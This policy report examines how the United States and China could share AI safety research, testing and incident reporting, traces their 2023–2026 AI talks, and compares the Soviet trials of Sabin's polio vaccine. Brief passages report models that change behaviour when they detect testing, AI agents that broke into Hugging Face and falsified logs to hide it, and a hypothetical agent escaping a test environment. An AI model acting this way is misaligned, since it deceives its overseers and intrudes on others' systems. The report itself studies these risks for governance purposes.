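# Dividing AI safety research and testing between rival great powers

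## What there is to divide, and the ways of dividing it

AI safety research is technical work on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by acting outside human control. The United States and China, which build the most advanced systems, both do some of this work, but they are rivals, and each sees AI as critical to its standing against the other. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) examines what the two rivals can usefully do together. The answer depends largely on the kind of safety work, because some kinds expose more than others or require one side to accept more from the other.

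### The work itself

More than a hundred researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on what the field should study. Their report, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sorts the research into four areas: assessing risk, building systems that do what their makers specify, controlling those systems once they are running, and preparing society for failures. Sorting by task is more useful for dividing the work between states, and the tasks are safeguards, evaluation, verification and incident reporting.

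A safeguard is anything that stops a model from doing harm or limits the damage. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the text a model learns from, train the finished model to refuse certain requests, or confine an AI agent (a system that plans and carries out several steps with little supervision) to a closed environment that contains its mistakes. Many safeguards are easy to remove once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and modify. The *Singapore Consensus* says that careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. It also says that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months.

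An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Benchmarks are evaluations that use standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Uplift studies measure how much further a would-be attacker gets with the model than without it. Scores depend heavily on the set-up, so the *Singapore Consensus* calls for testers to record the version of the system, the tools it had, the method they used to draw out its abilities and what they counted as success. Without these details, a score from a foreign laboratory is close to useless.

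A worse problem, which more paperwork cannot fix, is that some models now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Even an honest and skilled tester can therefore report a wrong result. When Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned the test so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning how far its behaviour and goals match what people intend.

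Verification confirms or refutes a claim that someone has made. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses a borrowed example to distinguish it from evaluation. An evaluator might try to find out what data a model learned from, while a verifier checks a developer's claim that it trained a particular model on a particular dataset. Engineers also use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification. Between states, the word means confirming that a government's claim about its own systems or conduct is true, for instance how many chips a data centre holds or how much computing went into training a model.

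Incident reporting is one of the four tasks. Existing public databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so they miss incidents the news didn't cover. Two states that want to report to each other need a common definition of an incident, a severity threshold, and a rule for who tells whom what. *Physical AI* (2026) adds two more needs, compatible event records and a reliable way to identify the model involved, since the developer and the operator may be in different countries. One part of such a scheme is an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious AI incident.

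### Who does it now, and why rivals might share it

Companies hold the models, so they do the testing that requires access nobody else has. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta contributed to the *Singapore Consensus*, as did staff of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Governments have set up public AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes also contributed. No contributor is listed as being from the American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

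China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, is more loosely organized and dates from February 2025. Its members include universities and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body with direct government ties. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay for China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that closeness to the state gives Chinese researchers influence at home but reduces their credibility abroad, because a foreign co-author cannot easily tell independent analysis from an official line.

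The United States and China already work together through their universities. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author. Cooperation between the two governments has been much more limited than academic or industrial contact.

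The usual argument for doing more is that harm crosses borders. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the safety of AI systems developed anywhere as an American concern, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of a superintelligent system, meaning one far beyond human ability. This argument is persuasive for accidents and for misuse by criminals or terrorists, but a government that expects to face a rival's AI-guided weapons has no obvious reason to want them to be more reliable. The *Singapore Consensus* compares the position to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but collaborate on safety information. The comparison makes the AI case look somewhat stronger than it is, since regulators can ground the aircraft makers' planes and no authority has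 similar power over Washington and Beijing.

Cost is a weaker reason. *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025), from the American technology-policy institute ITIF, summarises Daniel Castro's argument that joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing would reduce duplication. They would no doubt remove some, but pooling does not guarantee efficiency. Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER, the fusion reactor that several rival powers are building together, is nine years behind schedule. Duplication in testing is also useful, because two laboratories that reach the same result separately have checked each other.

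Sheehan also argues that without information about a rival's tests and guardrails, leaders in each capital will assume that the rival has given up on safety in order to win, which gives them a reason to hurry. There is already some evidence against that assumption. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, in which China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But while papers show that researchers care about a subject, they are poor evidence of what a company does before it releases a model, which is what a worried government would want to know.

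Cooperation can still leak secrets or strengthen the rival, and Bucknall and colleagues find that these risks vary with the kind of work.

### Five arrangements

States can divide safety work in at least five ways.

- In parallel work, each state does its own safety work on its own systems, and the two exchange lessons. Several leading developers have published frameworks that set out how they will assess and manage dangerous capabilities, and 17 Chinese companies have signed safety commitments that CAICT released. If the two groups compared notes on what their tests had missed, they would be working in parallel. Sheehan recommends this arrangement for the United States and China.
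- In split work, the states share out the tasks, and each relies on the other for the part it does not do. Language testing lends itself to this. Singapore AISI (2026), the city-state's AI safety institute, describes an exercise in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. If each country's testers took only their own language, the rest would have to accept results that they could not easily repeat.
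- In cross-testing, one state tests the other's system, or both test the same system and compare results. The American and British institutes did this as allies in 2024, with a pre-deployment test of OpenAI's model o1.
- In joint work, people from both states work as one team on one task. A paper with authors in Beijing and California is the everyday case. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes took a similar approach to a government test when they jointly evaluated whether AI agents could complete routine workflows without leaking data.
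- In outside checking, a third state or an international body tests or inspects what the rivals have done. Suppose that Singapore put the same questions to an American and a Chinese chatbot and published both sets of answers.

Bucknall and colleagues use a simpler scheme. They define coordination as parties acknowledging shared views or agreeing to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, and collaboration as parties pursuing shared goals jointly. Cooperation covers both. Their example of coordination is the statement that ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul in 2024, which affirmed a common intent but set up no joint effort. Their example of collaboration is the American and British testing of o1.

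Parallel work is coordination in this sense, and joint work is collaboration. The other three arrangements fit the distinction less neatly. Split work has a shared goal but separate teams, and each side depends on the other's part, with nothing to fall back on if it is done badly. Cross-testing is collaboration when both sides agree to it, but a state can download a rival's open-weight model and test it without asking, which is not cooperation. Outside checking involves another party, which the two-way distinction leaves out. The finer division is worth the extra terms because these differences determine who can detect a failure.

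### What trust and responsibility mean here

Nearly every discussion of rivals and safety eventually turns to trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* says that trusting someone requires accepting that they may let you down, relying on their competence to do the thing, and relying on their willingness to do it. Willingness depends on a rival's intentions, while competence covers its skill and, in safety work, the soundness of the results it hands over. A rival may have one without the other. A laboratory that sincerely wants to find a dangerous capability can run a poor test, and an excellent laboratory can find the capability and not report it.

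Monitoring the other side affects trust in its intentions and trust in its competence differently. According to the encyclopedia entry, past a certain point, the more one monitors and constrains people, the less one trusts them. Inspection therefore substitutes for trust in the other side's intentions. But it tends to increase trust in the other side's competence, since people usually come to respect a colleague's work by looking at it closely.

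Sheehan builds his proposal on this separation. He considers trust between the superpowers unrealistic and unnecessary, and he wants talks to give each side confidence that the other understands the technology and its risks. American officials cannot take Chinese officials' word that they test for a certain danger, but a long technical conversation often shows whether anyone has thought hard about the problem. That seems right, but such a conversation cannot establish that a given test result is correct, or that the company changed its model because of it.

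Responsibility splits in a similar way, into the duty to do a task, as when a laboratory is responsible for testing a model, and liability if the task fails. The two often fall on different parties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, explains that nuclear law commonly channels liability to the plant's operator, caps the amount, and requires insurance or a government indemnity. The operator is then liable for an accident even if a supplier had the duty to make the valve that failed.

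There is no settled rule for assigning responsibility for AI across borders. The *Singapore Consensus* finds that responsibility for AI agents is spread across developers, the businesses that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects. *Physical AI* calls for investigators to be able to trace responsibility through all the parties involved, even when they are in different countries. Sharing safety work between two states would add at least one more party. If an American company released a model after it passed a Chinese laboratory's tests, and the model then caused a disaster, each government could blame the other even if their duties were clearly divided on paper.

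### Learning from earlier efforts

Rivals have divided dangerous technical work before. Four questions make those efforts comparable with one another and with AI:

1. Who did what?
2. What could each side see of the other's work?
3. Who checked it?
4. Who was blamed when something went wrong?

The answer to the opening question shows how the arrangement worked in practice, which may differ from what was agreed. How much each side had to take on trust, and in which of the two senses, depended on what it could see and who checked. The question about blame covers what happened politically as well as what a contract or treaty said.

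The historical evidence comes from six efforts: the polio vaccine, smallpox eradication, nuclear test monitoring, assistance in securing a rival's nuclear weapons, the International Space Station, and coronavirus research. In each, people from rival states worked on a technical problem where a mistake could kill people or reveal secrets. Their arrangements differed, so they can be compared. The space station and the coronavirus research also led to open disputes about fault, which makes them more useful for studying blame than projects that ran smoothly.

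Six cases is a small number, and they differ from AI in important ways. The works that Hatz reviews list several differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software and hard to monitor, it changes fast, private companies dominate it, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Some of them also question the method itself, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without a particular agreement to see what it contributed, and the surviving record may be biased. Hatz still finds such comparisons useful because they supply concepts and warnings and widen the range of policies that people will consider. None of this requires the two technologies to be alike. It is also informative to find a mechanism that worked for warheads but would clearly fail for software.

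The selection favours efforts that states carried through, because these leave behind more data, participants and institutions for historians to study than efforts that collapsed early. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, never led to a working division of labour. On one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Because the cases are mostly completed projects, they can show how rivals ran shared work once they had agreed to it, but they are a poor guide to how often rivals agree.

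## The official talks between the United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese officials have held talks on AI in two periods, more than two years apart. The first began in November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI, but made no other commitments on the subject.

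### Geneva, Lima and the gap

The meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing treated the talks as another way to steady the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risk. Neither side promised to test anything or to tell the other about accidents.

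In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's analysts, writing before the second series of talks began, considered this the only concrete understanding the two states had reached on AI. The statement leaves open how far AI may influence that decision, for instance by interpreting early-warning data, and includes no means of verification. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two states to work out detailed rules for assessing the risk.

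The Geneva channel ended with the change of American administration in January 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the staffing: the channel was run by generalists and diplomats, with no institution behind them that both understood the models and had power over them. This explanation is plausible, but a new president who wanted the channel could have restaffed it, so lack of interest must be part of the explanation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let more than two years go by.

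### Beijing in May, Washington in September

The second run of talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced afterwards that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to Asia Society, the US government issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead gave the American account, listing talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and saying that they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Before the visit, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda.

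Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about four months. On 4 September, Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) described them as the first official talks between the two countries devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. But they were held as part of that month's economic and trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), names the chairs as Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's side of the trade talks.

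Xi then paid a state visit to Washington on 23–25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) contains its lines on the dialogue word for word, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains its line on terminology. The Chinese list of eight points is 新华网's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), with an English version in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

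| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Scope | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents |
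| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" | No such line |

The name is the most visible difference. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's Foreign Ministry, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and kept writing "artificial intelligence". The practical scope is probably the same in both texts, since the Trump administration uses the term simply as a new name for AI. But no present system is a superintelligence in the usual sense, so a strict reader could conclude that there is nothing to report through the channel yet. The difference in dates is small, since "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October.

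Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, so both apparently count the September session as an earlier one. On 8 October, however, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would hold its first meeting, and the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to "the competent department", according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The Foreign Ministry, which led for China in Geneva, therefore seems no longer to be in charge.

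Together, the texts commit the two states to exchanging views and setting up a channel, but contain nothing on testing models, sharing results or admitting inspectors. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. On a separate track, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and their working group met in Washington on 2–3 November to discuss additional channels (聯合新聞網, *深圳APEC「川習三會」前 中美政黨、軍事加強對話*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued such working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

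### What officials have said since

The more ambitious promises come from speeches and interviews, nearly all of them Bessent's. On 10 November he told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). An exchange of testing practices would fit within "risks and benefits", but neither September text requires it, and Bessent's expectation does not bind China.

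Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as being that no *major* military operation should start without a human. The first version covers every military decision an AI system makes, while the second allows AI to take smaller actions without a human. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The closest Chinese statement is a Xinhua line in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026),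 in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That line doesn't mention the military, though Xi may well have accepted what Bessent described.

Even the stricter version would resolve little without a definition of "involved", since the word covers an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

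The AI dialogue was scheduled separately from the leaders' summit in Shenzhen. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, eight days after the presidents met, and that officials were preparing it within the trade consultations. There is no confirmed account of the session itself, and the reports on Shenzhen don't describe an AI session there either. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, describes the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce as matters for that meeting but mentions no AI business. Because the same officials handle trade and AI, a quarrel over tariffs in Miami could easily stop the AI talks too.

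### How an incident channel would run

The channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed on, but they have not said how it would work. If an American company's AI agent escaped a test environment and broke into a Chinese university's network, a useful warning would have to pass through five steps.

1. The company reports the break-in to its own government. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. CAISI's agreements with American developers are voluntary. A company may also be slow to find out. When nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.
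2. The government decides whether the incident passes an agreed threshold. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The university break-in would count under Triolo's test and, if the agent damaged nothing, would not count under Chan's.
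3. Someone who understands the incident reaches a counterpart who also does. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the existing safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that anything touching nuclear command should go quickly to the leaders.
4. The notice goes out. At a minimum it would have to identify the affected network, the time, the model involved and whether the agent is still running.
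5. The other government replies. It confirms receipt, checks its own systems, asks questions and, one hopes, holds off from retaliating while it waits for answers.

The reporting threshold is the hardest of these to get right. If the governments wait for harm, the warning comes too late to prevent it. If they report every unauthorised access, they may send so many notices that nobody reads them carefully. A reasonable compromise would be to report any access that the developer cannot show it has stopped, plus any that reaches hospitals, power grids or similar systems, whether or not damage follows.

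Replies to notices get less attention than they should. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian warned in May that one side could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. A notice reduces that danger only if the sender learns that the other side has received and understood it. The two states therefore need a rule on how fast to answer and a contact who is available at any hour.

### Does giving notice admit fault?

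In the example, Washington would be telling Beijing that an American system had broken into a Chinese network. A lawyer might well advise against sending that message. The obvious precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had not disclosed the explosion until monitors in Sweden detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state must give notice of an accident when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in a way that could affect another state's safety. The state must report what happened, when and where, and the cause if it knows or assumes one. This duty applies whether or not anyone was at fault, and the convention has no rules on who pays for the damage.

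Giving notice therefore need not be a legal admission of fault. The United States and China could copy this principle in a single sentence stating that giving notice through the channel does not mean accepting liability. The company would want similar protection at home, because otherwise its report to its own government would be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit.

The political side is harder, and the comparison with nuclear accidents is less useful. Neighbouring countries can detect fallout, so a government that hides a large nuclear accident can expect them to find out. An intrusion into a computer network may go unnoticed for months, which makes staying silent far more tempting. A break-in by a runaway AI agent can also look just like the work of a spy agency, whereas nobody is likely to mistake a burning reactor for an attack on a neighbouring country. A state could also try to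 pass off real espionage as an accident.

This last problem is also a reason to give notice early. If a government reports a break-in before the victim finds it, that is some evidence that the government did not intend it. Claiming that it was unintended after the victim has complained sounds like an excuse. To prove the claim, the government would have to hand over logs showing what the agent was told to do and how it got in. The logs could reveal a weakness in the victim's network that other attackers might use, or methods that the developer wants to keep secret. Triolo therefore expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how it protects sensitive information.

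The 1986 convention also makes notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary. An AI channel would probably treat military systems the same way. That would make the channel easier to agree on, but it would leave out the incidents that a rival is most likely to mistake for an attack.

### Who can test and who can decide

Even a well-drafted channel needs officials on both sides who can use it. Asia Society's analysts argue that the two governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the bodies that know how to test advanced models are not the ones with the power to act on the results.

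CAISI has more people who can evaluate advanced models than any other part of the US government, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all let it test their models. But it cannot block a release, and it is politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office have far more influence, but they know more about networks and adversaries than about how models behave. Bessent has the president's backing, but his staff is small and his department does not normally deal with AI.

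An executive order of June 2026 is meant to join the two. Security agencies are to work with CAISI on classified tests of cyber capabilities, and developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release. But the scheme is voluntary and deals mainly with hacking. The gap is smaller at the Energy Department, whose nuclear specialists have run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024.

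China's agencies have a similar problem. The Cyberspace Administration approves generative AI services before launch, the industry ministry handles technical standards, and the police and state security ministries deal with cyber threats, but none of them specialises in the risks of the most advanced models. The people who know how to test models work at places such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no authority over companies. China's safety research network, CAISI's nearest counterpart, does not test models itself, though several of its members do. One of these, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it awkward to include in talks. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate principles, but it lacks the rank to direct the agencies that would have to carry them out.

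The September session fits this picture. Its two chairs were the countries' tariff negotiators, who have better access to their presidents than the Geneva delegations had, but neither runs a body that tests models. The analysis probably overstates how independent organisation is of politics, because a government that badly wanted an answer from its testers could quickly give them the authority to provide one. It accepts that mistrust remains fundamental, and its narrower point holds up well that even when leaders agree on something, somebody still has to be able to recognise a dangerous test result and be allowed to tell the other country about it.

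They suggest starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Neither government wants third parties to gain these capabilities, and China's official AI safety framework already lists the danger. They consider cyber operations more sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. But Triolo names a break-in by an AI agent as one of the likely triggers for the incident channel, so the two governments may be unable to put off discussing cyber operations for long.

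### What the talks amount to

The arrangement falls slightly short of even parallel work, because the September texts require the two sides to exchange views but not lessons from their safety work. It will become parallel work if officials compare how they test models before release, as Bessent expects. The incident channel adds a way for each side to warn the other but does not change who does the work. Each side would see only what the other chose to disclose, and nobody would check it. The texts also do not specify who is responsible for a failure.

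Nothing in the official talks provides for split work, cross-testing, joint work or outside checking. Cross-testing would face an immediate obstacle. Asia Society describes Chinese researchers who argue that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system, and American officials who tend to hear this as a request for American technology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on evaluation methods and red-teaming but says China would not accept a risk-assessment framework that the United States defined alone.

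Both governments were also competing harder while they prepared to talk. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the summit, Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Chip controls do not prevent officials from comparing safety tests, but they give China reason to suspect that a candid account of its models' capabilities would help Washington decide what to restrict next.

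Each power is building a group of partners. Pax Silica, an American initiative under the State Department official Jacob Helberg, aims to secure the supply chain for AI data centres. When a reporter asked on 16 November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, which Xi promoted at the APEC summit in November 2025. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. That conference, a G7 summit with AI executives in France, and a UN dialogue for all 193 member states took place within a few weeks of each other (Brookings, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals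 a widening US-China divide*).

These groupings matter most for outside checking, which needs a third party that both rivals accept. A Shanghai body founded by China would struggle to persuade the United States, and China would probably not welcome inspectors from an American supply-chain group. The United Nations is the obvious neutral venue, and China likes to work through it, but Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. For now, that leaves the checking to the two governments, or to smaller countries with good testers and decent relations with both.

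## Polio vaccine: American virus strains, Soviet trials

In 1959 and 1960, Soviet doctors gave tens of millions of young Soviets an American polio vaccine invented by Albert Sabin of the University of Cincinnati. The vaccine was not yet licensed in the United States. The Soviet trials were cross-testing, since one state tested the other's product. They were also split work, because the United States had no trial nearly as large and had to rely on the Soviet results.

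Popular accounts treat the story as a triumph. Franklin (2020), in *A Cold War vaccine*, finds it heartening, and Hotez (2014), in *Vaccine Diplomacy*, places it in a golden age of cooperation through vaccines. Horstmann (1991), the Yale polio specialist who inspected the trials for the World Health Organization (WHO), recalls in *The Sabin live poliovirus vaccination trials in the USSR, 1959* that Americans were at first somewhat sceptical of the Soviet results.

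Historians have added less flattering detail. Benison (1982), in *International medical cooperation*, attributes the Soviet interest to rising polio, which made American research hard to ignore. Vargha (2018), in *Sabin Saves the Day*, finds Cold War suspicion throughout the evaluation of the vaccine. Smirnova (2023), in *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization*, uses Soviet archives to document risks that the textbooks leave out.

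### Why Sabin needed a trial abroad

Poliovirus causes permanent paralysis in about one case in 200. The first successful vaccine, Jonas Salk's, contains killed virus and has to be injected. Sabin's is an oral vaccine containing live virus, weakened so that it should not cause paralysis. The weakened virus multiplies in the gut as natural poliovirus does, and vaccinated children shed it, so it can also immunise the people around them. But if it changes back into a dangerous form, which virologists call reversion, it could spread to people who never agreed to take the vaccine.

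By the time Sabin needed a mass trial, millions of American children had received Salk's vaccine. If they had then taken Sabin's and stayed healthy, nobody could have said which vaccine had protected them. Americans also had a recent reason to fear live virus. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories sold batches of Salk's vaccine that still contained live virus. The batches had passed the mandatory safety tests, but they permanently disabled 200 people and killed ten, according to *Vaccine Hesitancy*.

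Another reason, according to Sabin, was that the virus in vaccinated people's stools was more virulent than the virus in the vaccine, and only extensive tests could show how dangerous that was. He had tried the vaccine on 30 prisoners in Ohio, who received a fee and slightly shorter sentences, and later on about 100 adult volunteers, but these groups were too small to reveal a rare harm.

### How the strains reached Leningrad and Moscow

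Early in 1956 three Soviet virologists came to the United States to study the Salk vaccine. They were Mikhail Chumakov, who directed a new polio institute in Moscow, his wife and colleague Marina Voroshilova, and Anatoly Smorodintsev of the Institute of Experimental Medicine in Leningrad. They also visited Sabin's laboratory. Both governments had quietly approved the trip, according to Scientific American, though the visitors had to cross the country by rail. Sabin spent a month in the Soviet Union that June.

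Vargha writes that the FBI and the State Department supported the exchange, despite the Defense Department's warnings that the materials could help in making biological weapons. Smirnova found that sending strains to Chumakov required the Defense Department's authorisation. She also found that Sabin reported in detail to the Army on his conversations with the Soviet scientists, and to the State Department on their laboratories. The US government therefore learned something about Soviet virology in return for the strains.

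In March 1957, the Soviet Academy of Medical Sciences asked the health minister to let Smorodintsev test the vaccine. A month later, Smorodintsev had permission to test it in closed institutions in Leningrad, which in practice meant orphanages. Chumakov was busy producing Salk's vaccine and quarrelling with officials, and did not get all his permits for a mass trial until December 1958.

The Soviet scientists received the vaccine itself and could reproduce it. Sabin sent Chumakov enough for 300,000 children, and during 1959 Chumakov's institute learned, on Sabin's advice, to make its own vaccine from Sabin's virus. Sabin was glad of this. An American AI company that sent a Chinese laboratory its model's weights for testing would be giving away just as much, but it would probably be much less happy for the laboratory to copy its product.

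### The trials of 1957 to 1960

The trials grew very quickly. In the table below, the figures up to May 1959 come from Vargha and Smirnova, and the two annual totals from *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (Chumakov, Voroshilova and colleagues, 1961).

| Period | Where | People vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1958 | Smorodintsev's trials, beginning in Leningrad | 67, then 150, 2,010 and 20,000 |
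| To May 1959 | Baltic republics, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | More than 2 million |
| All of 1959 | Fourteen republics | About 15.2 million |
| 1960 | National campaign, mainly ages 2 months to 20 years | About 77.5 million |

Officials had intended to vaccinate 100,000 people, but Smirnova's archival records show that more than 500,000 were vaccinated in the first four months in Estonia, Lithuania and Kazakhstan alone. Mass vaccination had begun before the trials were over. Лашкевич (2013), in *История создания в 1959 г. живой вакцины из аттенуированных штаммов А. Сэбина*, describes a more careful start, with about 40,000 children in the three Baltic republics. Лашкевич (Lashkevich in English texts) co-wrote the 1961 report, so this is an insider's account. It may count only the children who received virus that Sabin had supplied directly.

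Chumakov's team studied whether the vaccine was safe and produced immunity, how people carried the virus afterwards and whether they passed it to others. To limit the danger of reversion, Chumakov recommended vaccinating nearly everyone at risk in a single campaign, so that the virus would not circulate for long. East German officials followed the same rule in 1960, as *Immunisation under conditions of scarcity* describes.

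The Soviet trials had no placebo group of comparable children who received an inert dose. Lashkevich acknowledges this and bases the case for the vaccine on the sharp fall in polio during an epidemic. In the Baltic republics, cases fell from about 1,000 a year to fewer than 20 in the third quarter of 1959. Elsewhere, polio fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level, and paralytic cases fell fivefold after the 1960 campaign.

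Such a fall is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, because polio rises and falls from year to year without any vaccine. Comparing a full year with one quarter also exaggerates the Baltic result, though less than it might, since most polio cases occur in late summer. Comparisons between regions provide further evidence. Smorodintsev's team saw the usual seasonal rise in unvaccinated areas but not where most children had taken the live vaccine, and Chumakov's team made comparisons with regions that had used Salk's vaccine. Nobody had assigned the regions at random, but chance is unlikely to explain falls this large in so many places.

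The Soviet teams found no paralysis due to the vaccine within a month of vaccination, but they may have missed some cases. The live vaccine does occasionally cause polio, and Smirnova cites a WHO estimate of 1.5 to 3.5 cases per million uses. At that rate the 1959 campaign would have caused roughly 20 to 50 cases, perhaps fewer because Salk's vaccine had already protected some of the children. The Soviet Union had between 17,000 and 22,000 cases of polio a year in the late 1950s, so doctors could easily have mistaken a few dozen vaccine-caused cases for ordinary polio.

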